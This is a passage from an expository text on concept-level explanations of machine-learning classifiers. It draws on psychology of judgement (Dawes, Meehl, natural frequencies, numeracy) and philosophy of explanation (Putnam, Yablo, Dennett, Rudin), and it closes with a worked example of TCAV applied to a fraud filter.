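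The averages deserve some caution because most of the laboratory tasks used a few unrelated cues, whereas real cues overlap. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also criticises earlier meta-analyses for failing to correct properly for measurement error and other flaws in the studies they pooled.

A good fit is also weak evidence about which weights a person uses, because different weights can produce similar answers. If X and Y are two unrelated cues on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though their weights are reversed. Dawes (1979) gives this example in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* and uses the same fact to explain why very crude formulas predict so well.

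### Simple formulas against expert judgement

Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed studies in which trained people and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as students' success. The formulas generally did better. About ten years later, according to Dawes, Meehl knew of only one study in which the people had predicted better, and Lewis Goldberg disputed that one.

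Dawes found that the weights do not have to be good. He put all the cues on the same scale, then compared judges with three kinds of formula: those fitted to the judges' predictions, those with random weights of the correct sign, and those with equal weights. The table shows the correlation between each set of predictions and the outcome.

| What was predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
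|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights were more accurate than the judges in every study, and random weights were more accurate than the formula fitted to the judges in three of the five, so the judges' exact weights contributed little. A plain sum came close even to the values of the ellipses, which the experimenters had calculated by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs. The admissions committee's 0.19 (fourth row) is weaker evidence than the other figures because it covers only 23 students.

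Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing cues and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them. He describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a weighted sum of the features they had coded did. This favours concept bottleneck models, in which people supply the concepts and a formula combines them.

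It also suggests that a reader can often do without a model's exact weights. Suppose she ignores the email filter's weights and gives each email one point each for time pressure, a problem alert and an attachment request, subtracts one for an operational tone, and expects a flag if the total is at least one. Her count agrees with the filter on 15 of the 16 possible combinations of these concepts. The exception is an email with a problem alert, an attachment request and an operational tone but no time pressure. Her count flags it, but the filter gives it a probability of exactly 0.5, which is just too low for a flag. Such a count would match a filter with one dominant weight much less closely.

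Later evidence on experts is less one-sided than Dawes's. William Grove and his colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts in a small minority. Meehl himself said that one should ignore a formula's prediction that a man will go to the cinema tonight if the man has just broken his leg. A reader who knows that the notice from the IT department is genuine can likewise overrule a formula.

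### Do people know their own weights?

In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people are poor at describing how much weight they give each cue. They typically overestimate how much they use minor cues, when a few major ones account for most of their judgements. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued more generally in 1977 that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often guesses after the fact. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the usual correlation between the weights people report and those inferred from their choices.

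People may have trouble stating their own weights partly because they have to write them down as numbers. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) asked students to judge possible roommates and later to pick out their own weights from a display that included other students' weights. Many could do it, even though earlier studies had suggested that people knew their own weights poorly. Doctors did less well on a similar test in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, where 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated themselves than the ones researchers had derived from their prescriptions. Someone who fails to recognise her weights may therefore simply find it hard to read a policy in that form.

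The fitted weights can also be wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these tests compare two reconstructions of a person's policy, one from statistics and one from her own description. A mismatch could come from a mistake in either. The statistical reconstruction is an imperfect standard because very different weights can fit the same judgements.

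The most favourable evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed in nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to a person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to guess the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

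About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people still left correlations of 0.75 and 0.82. Other participants, who saw all of someone's choices and earned money for inferring the weights correctly, were less accurate than the person who had chosen. This suggests that people have some direct knowledge of their weights. However, the people choosing knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and only 35% to 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used to turn weights into choices. The choices were also based on personal taste, and it may be easier to know that you care most about a big kitchen than to know how you detect fraud.

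### Adding cues, remembering cases and learning without words

People add more easily than they multiply. Peter Juslin, Linnea Karlsson and Henrik Olsson proposed in 2008 that people use two methods to estimate an outcome from several cues. If each cue adds a fixed amount to the outcome, they can work out these amounts and add them one at a time. If the effect of one cue depends on another, they judge new cases by their resemblance to cases they remember, as in the exemplar account of concepts. In three experiments, people shifted from adding to remembering, as predicted.

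Later work suggests that this shift depends on presenting the cues as numbers. People who saw the cues described in words tended to rely on remembered cases even when adding would have worked, so presenting numbers instead helped when the task required adding and sometimes hurt when it didn't. When a model simply adds its inputs, a numerical explanation may encourage people to use the right method.

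Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) found that people also use additive rules when probability theory requires a different rule. The participants' answers were surprisingly accurate, but they found the correct combination consistently only when the problem was framed as addition. The email filter's score is a sum of concept contributions, but its probability is not. In the example email, the time pressure and the removal of the operational tone each add 1.5 points to the score, but the first raises the probability by 35 percentage points and the second by only 26. A reader who expects each concept to change the probability by a fixed amount will be wrong, so it would be better to show her the contributions to the score.

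The effort of combining cues does not seem to be what leads people to simplify by adding them. Three experiments in Slovic and Brehmer's *Information integration in multiple-cue judgments* (1980) did not support the idea that this effort leads people to treat a curved relationship as a straight line.

People can even learn to combine quantities in ways that they cannot put into words. Gregory Ashby and his colleagues showed people discs of stripes that varied in width and tilt. In some tasks, a simple rule separated two categories, such as "wide stripes belong to A". In others, the category depended on both features, and a disc belonged to A if its tilt was large relative to its stripe width. Tilt and width have no common unit, so there is no natural way to say how much of one makes up for the other. People still learn such categories well after hundreds of attempts with feedback, often without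 being able to explain how they do it.

Ashby thinks this learning uses a different brain system from the one that tests verbal rules. In support of his view, Todd Maddox, Ashby and Corey Bohil found in 2003 that delaying feedback by a few seconds impaired learning of the diagonal categories but not of the simple rules. John Dunn, Ben Newell and others dispute that there are two systems. They found that the effect of the delay depended on what people saw on the screen while they waited. Either way, people can combine the two quantities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human judgement uses only named concepts.

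It is also uncertain how much of this learning is unconscious. In a popular task, people predict rain or sunshine from cards that each make one outcome more likely. Earlier researchers had claimed that people do this well without knowing how. David Lagnado and his colleagues re-examined this claim in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006) by asking more careful questions about the cards and people's own strategies. Their participants learned to use four cues and knew fairly accurately how the task worked and how they were making their judgments.

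### Applying someone else's weights

A person who reads a model's explanation usually gets a list of weights and no practice, whereas someone who has learned to sort striped discs has had hundreds of corrections. The lens-model studies offer some evidence on whether such a list helps. Experimenters told some participants how the cues related to the outcome, for example by giving them the correct weights. Other participants got only the right answer after each judgement, or a description of their own weights. Karelaia and Hogarth found that only information about the real relationships reliably improved performance, measured as G × R_s, with a benefit of about 0.1 after they allowed for differences between the studies. People can therefore use weights they did not discover themselves, though the gain is modest.

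Kenneth Hammond and David Summers argued in 1972 that knowing the right weights and applying them consistently are separate skills, and that a person with the first may still make erratic judgements for lack of the second, which they called cognitive control. In the lens-model equation, such a person has a high G and a low R_s. A calculator removes this problem for four weights or for 512, but it also does the reasoning for her, and she may learn nothing about which emails the model will flag. Experimenters have run a fairer test by asking people to predict the output of linear models themselves, using models with two and eight features.

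### Percentages and natural frequencies

People's success with numbers also depends on the form the numbers take. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students a set of problems like the following. Of women in a certain age group, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of those without. How likely is a woman with a positive mammogram to have cancer? The answer requires Bayes' rule:

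$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 0.078$$

Many people guess close to 80%, because they mistake the share of women with cancer who test positive for the share of women testing positive who have cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also stated the problems in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one group. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them, or 7.8%, have cancer. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% of those with natural frequencies.

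Counts help only when they come from the same 1,000 women, so that the reader can compare 8 with 95 directly and has less to calculate. "80 out of 100 women with cancer" is no more helpful than "80%", because it doesn't show how few women have cancer to begin with. Some psychologists think the benefit comes from seeing how the groups fit inside each other, which a diagram can also show, and not from anything special about frequencies.

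Later research found a smaller average effect. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 35 articles in 2017 and estimated that about 4% of people solve such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. The better format makes a large difference, but about three quarters of people still fail with natural frequencies. Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss identified one reason in 2018, when they found that many students who received natural frequencies converted them back into probabilities before they started.

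### Gist and exact numbers

Even people who understand a number may not use it when they decide. According to Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory, people store a message in two ways at once, as a verbatim memory of the exact words and figures and as a gist memory of what the message means to them. Verbatim memory fades sooner, and adults prefer to decide by the simplest gist that settles the question.

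Reyna and Brainerd tested this with a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the same options are described in terms of deaths (400 die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do), most people prefer the gamble. On the gist account, people compare "some are saved" with "perhaps nobody is saved" in the first version, and "some die" with "perhaps nobody dies" in the second. When Reyna and Brainerd removed the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved, or nobody dies, readers could still work out the expected numbers, but their preferences no longer differed between the two versions.

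David Mandel offered a different explanation in 2014. He argued that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and in his experiments the difference between the versions vanished when he wrote "exactly 200". If he is right, people paid attention to the numbers but interpreted them differently from the experimenters.

For the email filter, the gist is which concepts count towards fraud and which count against it. That was enough to predict the filter's output for the chatty email with a deadline and an attachment request. For a businesslike email with only a deadline, the reader also needs to know that the two weights cancel and that the intercept is negative. People who remember only the gist will therefore predict the clear cases well and have trouble with the close ones.

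### Differences in numeracy

People also differ greatly in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In the OECD's 2023 survey of adult skills, about a quarter of adults scored at or below the lowest of its main levels, which covers little more than simple arithmetic and basic percentages. Even among the well-educated American adults whom Isaac Lipkus and his colleagues tested in 2001, only about one in five could convert "1 in 1,000" into a percentage. An explanation that gives a fraud probability of 0.62 and four weights as decimals will therefore suit some readers much better than others.

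High numeracy does not always lead to better judgement, though. In 2006, Ellen Peters and her colleagues offered people a prize for drawing a coloured jelly bean from one of two bowls, one with 9 coloured beans out of 100 and the other with 1 out of 10. About a third of the less numerate people chose the first bowl, which gives the worse chance, compared with about 5% of the more numerate. But in another experiment the more numerate people made the odder judgement, rating a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 as more attractive when losing cost 5 cents than when it cost nothing. Peters and her colleagues think the tiny loss made the $9 look good by comparison, and that more numerate people are more likely to draw such comparisons even when they are irrelevant.

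## Philosophical arguments for and against explaining at the level of concepts

The psychological case for concepts is that people have limited memory and find arithmetic hard. Several philosophers argue that even someone without these limits can be better served by a less detailed explanation than by the full list of 512 activations and weights, because the extra detail hides what the outcome depended on.

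### A square peg and a round hole

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in his 1975 essay *Philosophy and our mental life*. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg, fifteen sixteenths of an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could explain this by listing the position of every atom and calculating every path the peg could take. Or she could point out that the board and peg are rigid and that the peg is too big for the round hole, since the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. Putnam thought the second explanation was far better because, besides being shorter, it identifies the features that determined the result and works equally well for a peg made of wood or steel.

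Suppose engineers retrain the 512-activation filter on the same emails, but from different random starting values. Activation 217 will now respond to something else, so an explanation that mentions it is useless for the new filter. If both filters flag emails because they hurry the reader, "it hurries the reader" explains the verdicts of both. The parallel with the peg is imperfect, though, because shape and rigidity do determine whether a peg fits, whereas time pressure in an email helps determine the verdict only if the network treats such emails alike, which someone has to check.

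Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that Putnam had only expressed a preference. Putnam's explanation applies to many pegs but gives less detail than the atomic explanation of a single peg, and Sober saw no objective reason to prefer breadth to depth. One can answer that the list of atoms doesn't show which of them mattered. The physicist could find out by varying the atoms and repeating her calculation, but she would learn that only shape and rigidity matter.

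### Proportionality

Stephen Yablo made the idea of needless detail more precise in his 1992 article "Mental Causation". In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo held that the target's being red caused the peck and that its being scarlet did not, because a cause should be proportional to its effect, containing everything the effect required and nothing more.

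Yablo later stated a test for this in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Sophie would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet, so red screens off scarlet, and "scarlet" is too specific. She would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red, so "coloured" is too general.

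The same test applies to an email with a Friday deadline. If the filter would have flagged it with any other deadline, "time pressure" is the proportional cause. If the filter reacts only to the word "Friday", "time pressure" is too general, and "it contains the word Friday" is the better explanation, even though it makes less sense to the reader. A proportional explanation therefore uses the distinctions the model makes, and it uses human concepts only where they match those distinctions.

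The right amount of detail also depends on the question. Rewording the deadline might change many of the 512 activations slightly and lower the probability from 0.62 to 0.61 without changing the verdict. An explanation of why the filter flagged the email can leave out the exact wording, unless it also has to explain why the probability was exactly 0.62. The argument therefore supports concepts better for explaining verdicts than for explaining exact probabilities.

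Lawrence Shapiro and Sober found a problem with Yablo's strict version in 2012. Suppose Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22, and X is in fact 3. If a cause may contain nothing unnecessary, then X's being 3 did not cause Y to be 6, because 22 would also have made Y 6, and that conclusion is hard to believe. James Woodward accepts the objection in *Proportionality* (2021), on The Brains Blog, and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. He considers "scarlet" a true but inferior answer because it omits the fact that Sophie would have pecked at other reds, and "coloured" a worse one because it implies that she would have pecked at blue.

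According to the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Woodward has also given up the claim that proportionality requires high-level explanations, and now holds only that it permits them. The complete physical causes of an event would best satisfy his version of proportionality, but he points out that nobody ever knows them. This defence of high-level explanations works for pegs and pigeons but not for a neural network, because a computer can list every weight and activation. Anyone who prefers to explain a network through concepts must argue either that people cannot use the list or, as Yablo does, that unnecessary detail in itself makes an explanation worse.

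Philosophers usually appeal to their readers' intuitions about Sophie. Woodward knew of hardly any experiments on whether people in general prefer proportional causes. He names one exception, a series by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng (2000), which found that proportionality strongly influenced people's judgements.

### Who chooses the variables?

An explanation compares what happened with some alternative, and the choice of alternative can determine which explanation is judged better. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, makes this criticism of Woodward's theory, which counts a factor as a cause if intervening on it would change the outcome. Woodward's earlier version of proportionality requires each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. "Red rather than not red" meets this condition, since Sophie pecks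 in one case and not in the other. But "scarlet rather than cyan" meets it too, so the condition gives no reason to prefer red.

A defender could add that the alternatives should cover all the ways the effect might come about. "Scarlet rather than cyan" then loses because it leaves out crimson and green. But suppose Sophie would also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. The best explanation would then be "she saw a red target, or got food, or was tickled, or had her cerebellum stimulated", which nobody would give as an explanation of a peck. Franklin-Hall also considers requiring the relationship to hold under many background conditions. This seems to count against the long list, which depends on more conditions than "red" alone, since red targets work only in good light and food only under conditions of its own. However, one can write these conditions into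 the list ("a red target in good light, or food where enough air circulates"), and the result is even more absurd but passes every test.

Franklin-Hall concludes that Woodward's theory recommends sensible high-level explanations only after somebody has excluded the strange variables. One could exclude them by allowing only natural properties, or only things that people can control, as John Campbell has proposed. Her own approach, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, is to look for the causes that do the most to make the event stable while adding the least detail.

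This criticism matters for concept-level explanations of models because someone usually chooses the concepts before measuring their influence. Kim and colleagues' method scores any concept for which the user supplies examples. A high score for "striped" means that the network is sensitive to something in those examples, but it doesn't show that "striped" describes the network better than a concept nobody tried.

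In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) defended Woodward's theory. On that theory, the purpose of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Someone who learns only that Sophie saw red or got food or was tickled doesn't know which of these to change. The explanation that Sophie saw red is specific enough to identify what to change and general enough to cover every shade. This defense deals well with the long lists of alternatives, but it leaves open whose interventions count. A person writing an email can remove a deadline, while an engineer can set activation 217 to zero, so they may need different explanations of the same verdict.

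Testing what would have happened otherwise can also make an irrelevant concept look like a cause. In an example from *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a coin makes a certain sound when it hits the floor because of its size and shape. A coin of a different value would have had a different size or shape, so the sound depends in some sense on the value, even though the value is irrelevant to it. Similarly, if nearly all the hurried emails in a collection contain a link, "time pressure" may appear to determine the filter's verdicts when the link does. Separating the two effects requires hurried emails without links and unhurried emails with links.

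### Real patterns

A high-level description ignores detail and will sometimes be wrong, which raises the question of whether it describes anything real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) discusses 900-dot pictures printed by a program as bars of ten black and ten white dots, with random errors. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

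Information theory makes it possible to calculate the saving. If a fraction *q* of *n* dots is wrong, then listing the errors takes on average at least

$$n\,[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)]$$

bits. For 900 dots, that is about 73 bits if 1% are wrong, 730 if a quarter are wrong and 900 if half are wrong. The bars are therefore still a real pattern in a picture with 25% errors, as long as the rule itself takes fewer than 170 bits. With 50% errors, nothing remains of them.

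Someone who already has 10,000 emails, half of which the filter flags, needs 10,000 bits to record its verdicts one by one. If the rule "it flags emails that hurry the reader" gives the right verdict for 90% of them, correcting the other 1,000 takes about 4,700 bits. The rule therefore describes a real pattern in the filter's behaviour despite its mistakes.

More than one pattern can be real at once. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a sequence. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule with only 5% errors, and both make money. The better rule depends on how serious mistakes are and how much effort the calculation takes, so someone sorting email and a bank deciding whether to freeze an account could reasonably choose differently.

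Dennett's other example, the Game of Life, resembles a neural network more closely because everything about it can be inspected. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and people can predict where a glider will go without computing any cells, unless debris gets in its way. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and similar shapes, on a grid of about ten trillion cells. Someone who knew what it was could predict its next move by thinking about chess, and this way of describing it would still be useful to them if they also knew the rule for the cells completely.

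Dennett's test is permissive because it concerns only behaviour. By Dennett's account, Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour is also a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replied that many small causes can produce order without any orderly process behind it. If he is right, a filter could penalise hurry even though nothing inside it corresponds to hurry. Knowing that it penalises hurry would be enough for a reader who wants to predict its verdicts, but an engineer who wants to remove this tendency needs to know what happens inside. Researchers now have formal tests of whether a high-level description fits a network's workings.

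### Understanding without exact calculation

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks call a theory intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without performing exact calculations. One of their examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Heating makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls of a closed container harder and more often, and the pressure rises. A physicist can see this without solving an equation. But an oracle that always predicted the pressure correctly would give her no understanding of gases.

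By this standard, the email filter with four concepts is intelligible. Anyone who knows which concepts count towards fraud can see that adding a deadline to an email makes the filter more likely to flag it. The network with 512 activations is like the oracle, even though all its numbers are public. But de Regt and Dieks make intelligibility depend on people's skills, so their account doesn't favour everyday concepts as such. A statistician may see the consequences of a short weight vector at a glance, while a reader who doesn't know what "operational tone" means won't understand the table.

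J. D. Trout warned in 2002 that a sense of understanding is poor evidence of real understanding, because overconfidence and hindsight can both produce that sense. De Regt and Dieks avoid much of this problem by requiring an ability that others can test. They also require the theory to meet the usual scientific standards, such as agreement with observation, so someone who can quickly derive predictions from a false story about the filter doesn't understand it.

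### Simplifications that are true enough

However, an explanation of a model can be partly false and still be useful. Catherine Elgin argued in "True Enough" (2004), and later in a book of the same name, that science depends on statements known to be false. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no space and don't attract each other. No real gas is like this, but air at ordinary pressure comes close enough that the difference is negligible. Elgin thinks the law does more than approximate the truth, because leaving out size and attraction draws attention to how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other in real gases.

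She calls a statement true enough if its departure from the truth doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. "Time pressure counts towards fraud" could be true enough for a network in which the effect of a deadline varies somewhat with the rest of the message. It would not be true enough if a deadline lowered the score in emails from banks and the reader worked at a bank. Physicists also know roughly where the gas law fails, at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns to liquid. Readers of a concept-level explanation rarely know where it fails, so they can't tell whether it holds for the email in front of them.

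### Which concepts support predictions

Even a concept that fits every known case can be useless for predicting the next one. Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second generalisation implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. Only "green" is projectible, meaning that past cases are a reason to expect the same of new ones. Goodman's explanation was that people have successfully used "green" in many earlier predictions but have never done so with "grue".

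A researcher takes the same risk when she names what a model responds to. Suppose she has tested the filter only on English emails. "It flags hurried emails" and "it flags hurried emails in English" fit her results equally well, but only the first implies that the filter will flag a hurried email in French. She prefers the simpler concept because it has worked well for describing people and their messages, not because it has worked well for describing neural networks.

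W. V. Quine tried to explain in "Natural Kinds" (1969) why people's concepts work as well as they do. He thought that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection favoured those whose sense of similarity led to successful predictions. Scientists have still had to replace many intuitive groupings with better ones. Colour, for example, helps people find ripe fruit but matters little in physics. Classifiers are also too recent for natural selection to have adapted human concepts to their behaviour.

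Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed experimentally that some projectible features are not human concepts. They altered pictures very slightly so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the pictures with the mistaken answers. To a person, the collection looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. But a new network trained only on this collection classified about 63% of normal pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The slight alterations must have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in normal pictures, although people cannot see these patterns and have no concept of them. An explanation limited to familiar words will miss them.

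### What numbers can express

Rudolf Carnap gave a reason to prefer quantities over categories in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He distinguished classificatory concepts such as "warm", comparative ones such as "warmer than" and quantitative ones such as temperature. Someone who knows two objects' temperatures can work out which is warmer and, after choosing a threshold, which are warm, but nobody can work out a temperature from "warm" alone. Carnap later added that with numbers, people don't have to memorise a separate word for every degree of warmth and can state exact laws.

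The email filter loses information in the same way when it records time pressure only as present or absent. Imagine a version that measures time pressure from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by the same weight of 1.5. For the example email, with a problem alert and an operational tone, the score is

$$s = -0.5 + 1.5u + 1.0 - 1.5 = 1.5u - 1.0$$

where *u* is the amount of time pressure. The filter flags the email only if *u* is above two thirds. A threat to close the account within the hour might have a *u* of 1, which gives a probability of 0.62. A request to reply this week might have a *u* of 0.6, which gives 0.48 and no flag. An explanation that reports "time pressure: present" for both emails cannot account for the difference.

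This is an argument against yes-or-no categories, not against concepts, because temperature is a concept too. An explanation can include both a name and a number, as in "time pressure: 0.6". Carnap also thought that scientists should improve everyday concepts where they can. Zoologists replaced the old idea of a fish, which included whales, with a narrower one that let them make more generalisations. Someone explaining a model could likewise redefine "time pressure" to fit the model's behaviour better, as long as readers learn the new meaning.

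### The dispute about opaque models

When philosophers and computer scientists apply these ideas to machine learning, they disagree most about whether a simplified account of an opaque model is an explanation at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that it is not. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, while any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

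Rudin proposes instead building models that people can follow. Her main example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes. It can use more than 130 factors, and its workings are secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a three-rule model that is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

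Rudin's argument is strongest for data that people have already recorded in meaningful categories, such as the age and earlier offences in court records. Emails do not come with concepts such as time pressure already labelled. A table of concepts and weights could therefore match every output of a filter and still not replace it, because something must first detect the time pressure in the text. In concept bottleneck models, the final step follows her advice, but a neural network still detects the concepts.

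In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Andrés Páez proposed aiming for understanding instead of explanation. Many philosophers hold that an explanation has to be true, and simplified models of a classifier are not strictly true of it. Páez would judge a simplified model by whether it helps a particular group of people with their purposes. Will Fleisher developed a similar idea in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). To the objection that an explanation produced by a separate, simpler system is a mere rationalisation, because that system works quite differently from the original, Fleisher answers that scientists learn from models such as the ideal gas, which also work differently from what they represent.

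The comparison with the ideal gas helps only if the explanation's omissions are harmless, as Elgin requires. An explanation that fails for one email in ten may be a reasonable idealisation if the failures are spread evenly and the reader wants a general picture of the filter. If the failures are concentrated in unusual emails, it will mislead her where she most needs an explanation. Fleisher's argument answers the objection that every simplified explanation is in principle a rationalisation, but it doesn't answer Rudin's practical worry about a single defendant.

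Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that scientists can use an opaque model to understand the world if enough independent evidence connects the model with the thing it represents. A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs can add to doctors' understanding because they already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, but a network meant to detect sexual orientation from faces cannot, because there is no comparable evidence about what would link the two. In her view, this lack of evidence limits understanding more than the network's complexity does. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagreed in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), arguing that failing to understand a network also limits what scientists can understand with it.

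Applied to the email filter, Sullivan's question is whether fraudsters really use time pressure and why it works on their victims. Someone could know this without knowing whether the filter uses time pressure, and vice versa. A concept-level explanation can be wrong about the filter but right about fraud, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan doubted that people need to understand such models as often as researchers assume. She argued that "interpretability" has no clear meaning and that people usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying trust or detecting discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve these aims. A regulator can test whether a lending model rejects one group more often than another without knowing how the model works, and a long record of accuracy can justify relying on a model. This argument is persuasive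 when the outcomes are known and conditions stay the same. A good record is less useful when someone has a particular reason to doubt the verdict on one email, or when fraudsters have changed their methods.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argued in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that research on the internal causes of a network's behaviour depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which is roughly that people can understand the explanations of what networks do. Putnam could assume this because everyone already had the concepts of shape and rigidity before asking why the peg got stuck.

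If the arguments for high-level explanation are sound, a concept-level explanation can be good even for a reader with unlimited memory and skill at arithmetic, provided its concepts track the differences that change the model's output. Examples about pegs or pigeons can't show whether "time pressure" does this for a particular filter, which has to be tested empirically.

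## How a model's internal numbers are turned into concepts

To find out whether "time pressure" describes a filter, researchers must connect the phrase to the filter's activations. They do this in three main ways. They can test a finished model for a concept they have in mind, build a model that has to base its output on concepts they have chosen, or let an algorithm search the activations for recurring patterns and name the patterns afterwards.

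### Testing a finished model for a chosen concept

In Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user chooses the concept. To test an image classifier for "striped", she runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations of one layer. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. She then fits a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector *v* has length 1 and is perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.

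The next step is to find out whether moving in this direction makes the network more inclined to answer "zebra". For each picture of a zebra, the user computes the gradient of the zebra score, a list that gives for each activation how fast the score rises as that activation increases. Multiplying the gradient by *v*, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the rate of change in the direction of the concept:

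$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the activations that picture *x* produces, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive.

Suppose a fraud filter has a layer of only two units, and that the direction for time pressure is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). For five fraudulent emails, the calculation might look like this:

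| Email | Gradient | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.18 + 0.32 | +0.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.30 − 0.20 | +0.1 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.12 + 0.32 | +0.2 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.06 + 0.04 | +0.1 |
| 5 | (−1.0, −1.5) | −0.60 − 1.20 | −1.8 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. But the average of the five is −0.18, because time pressure lowers the fifth email's score far more than it raises the others. The TCAV score uses only the sign of each effect, and Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that also includes the size.

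The user also has to choose a layer. In the filter with 512 activations, the last layer feeds straight into the weighted sum, so the gradient of the filter's score is the same weight vector for every email, and a TCAV score computed there can only be 0 or 1. Earlier layers give more varied but less reliable scores because, as Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRAFT*, gradients get noisier with distance from the output.

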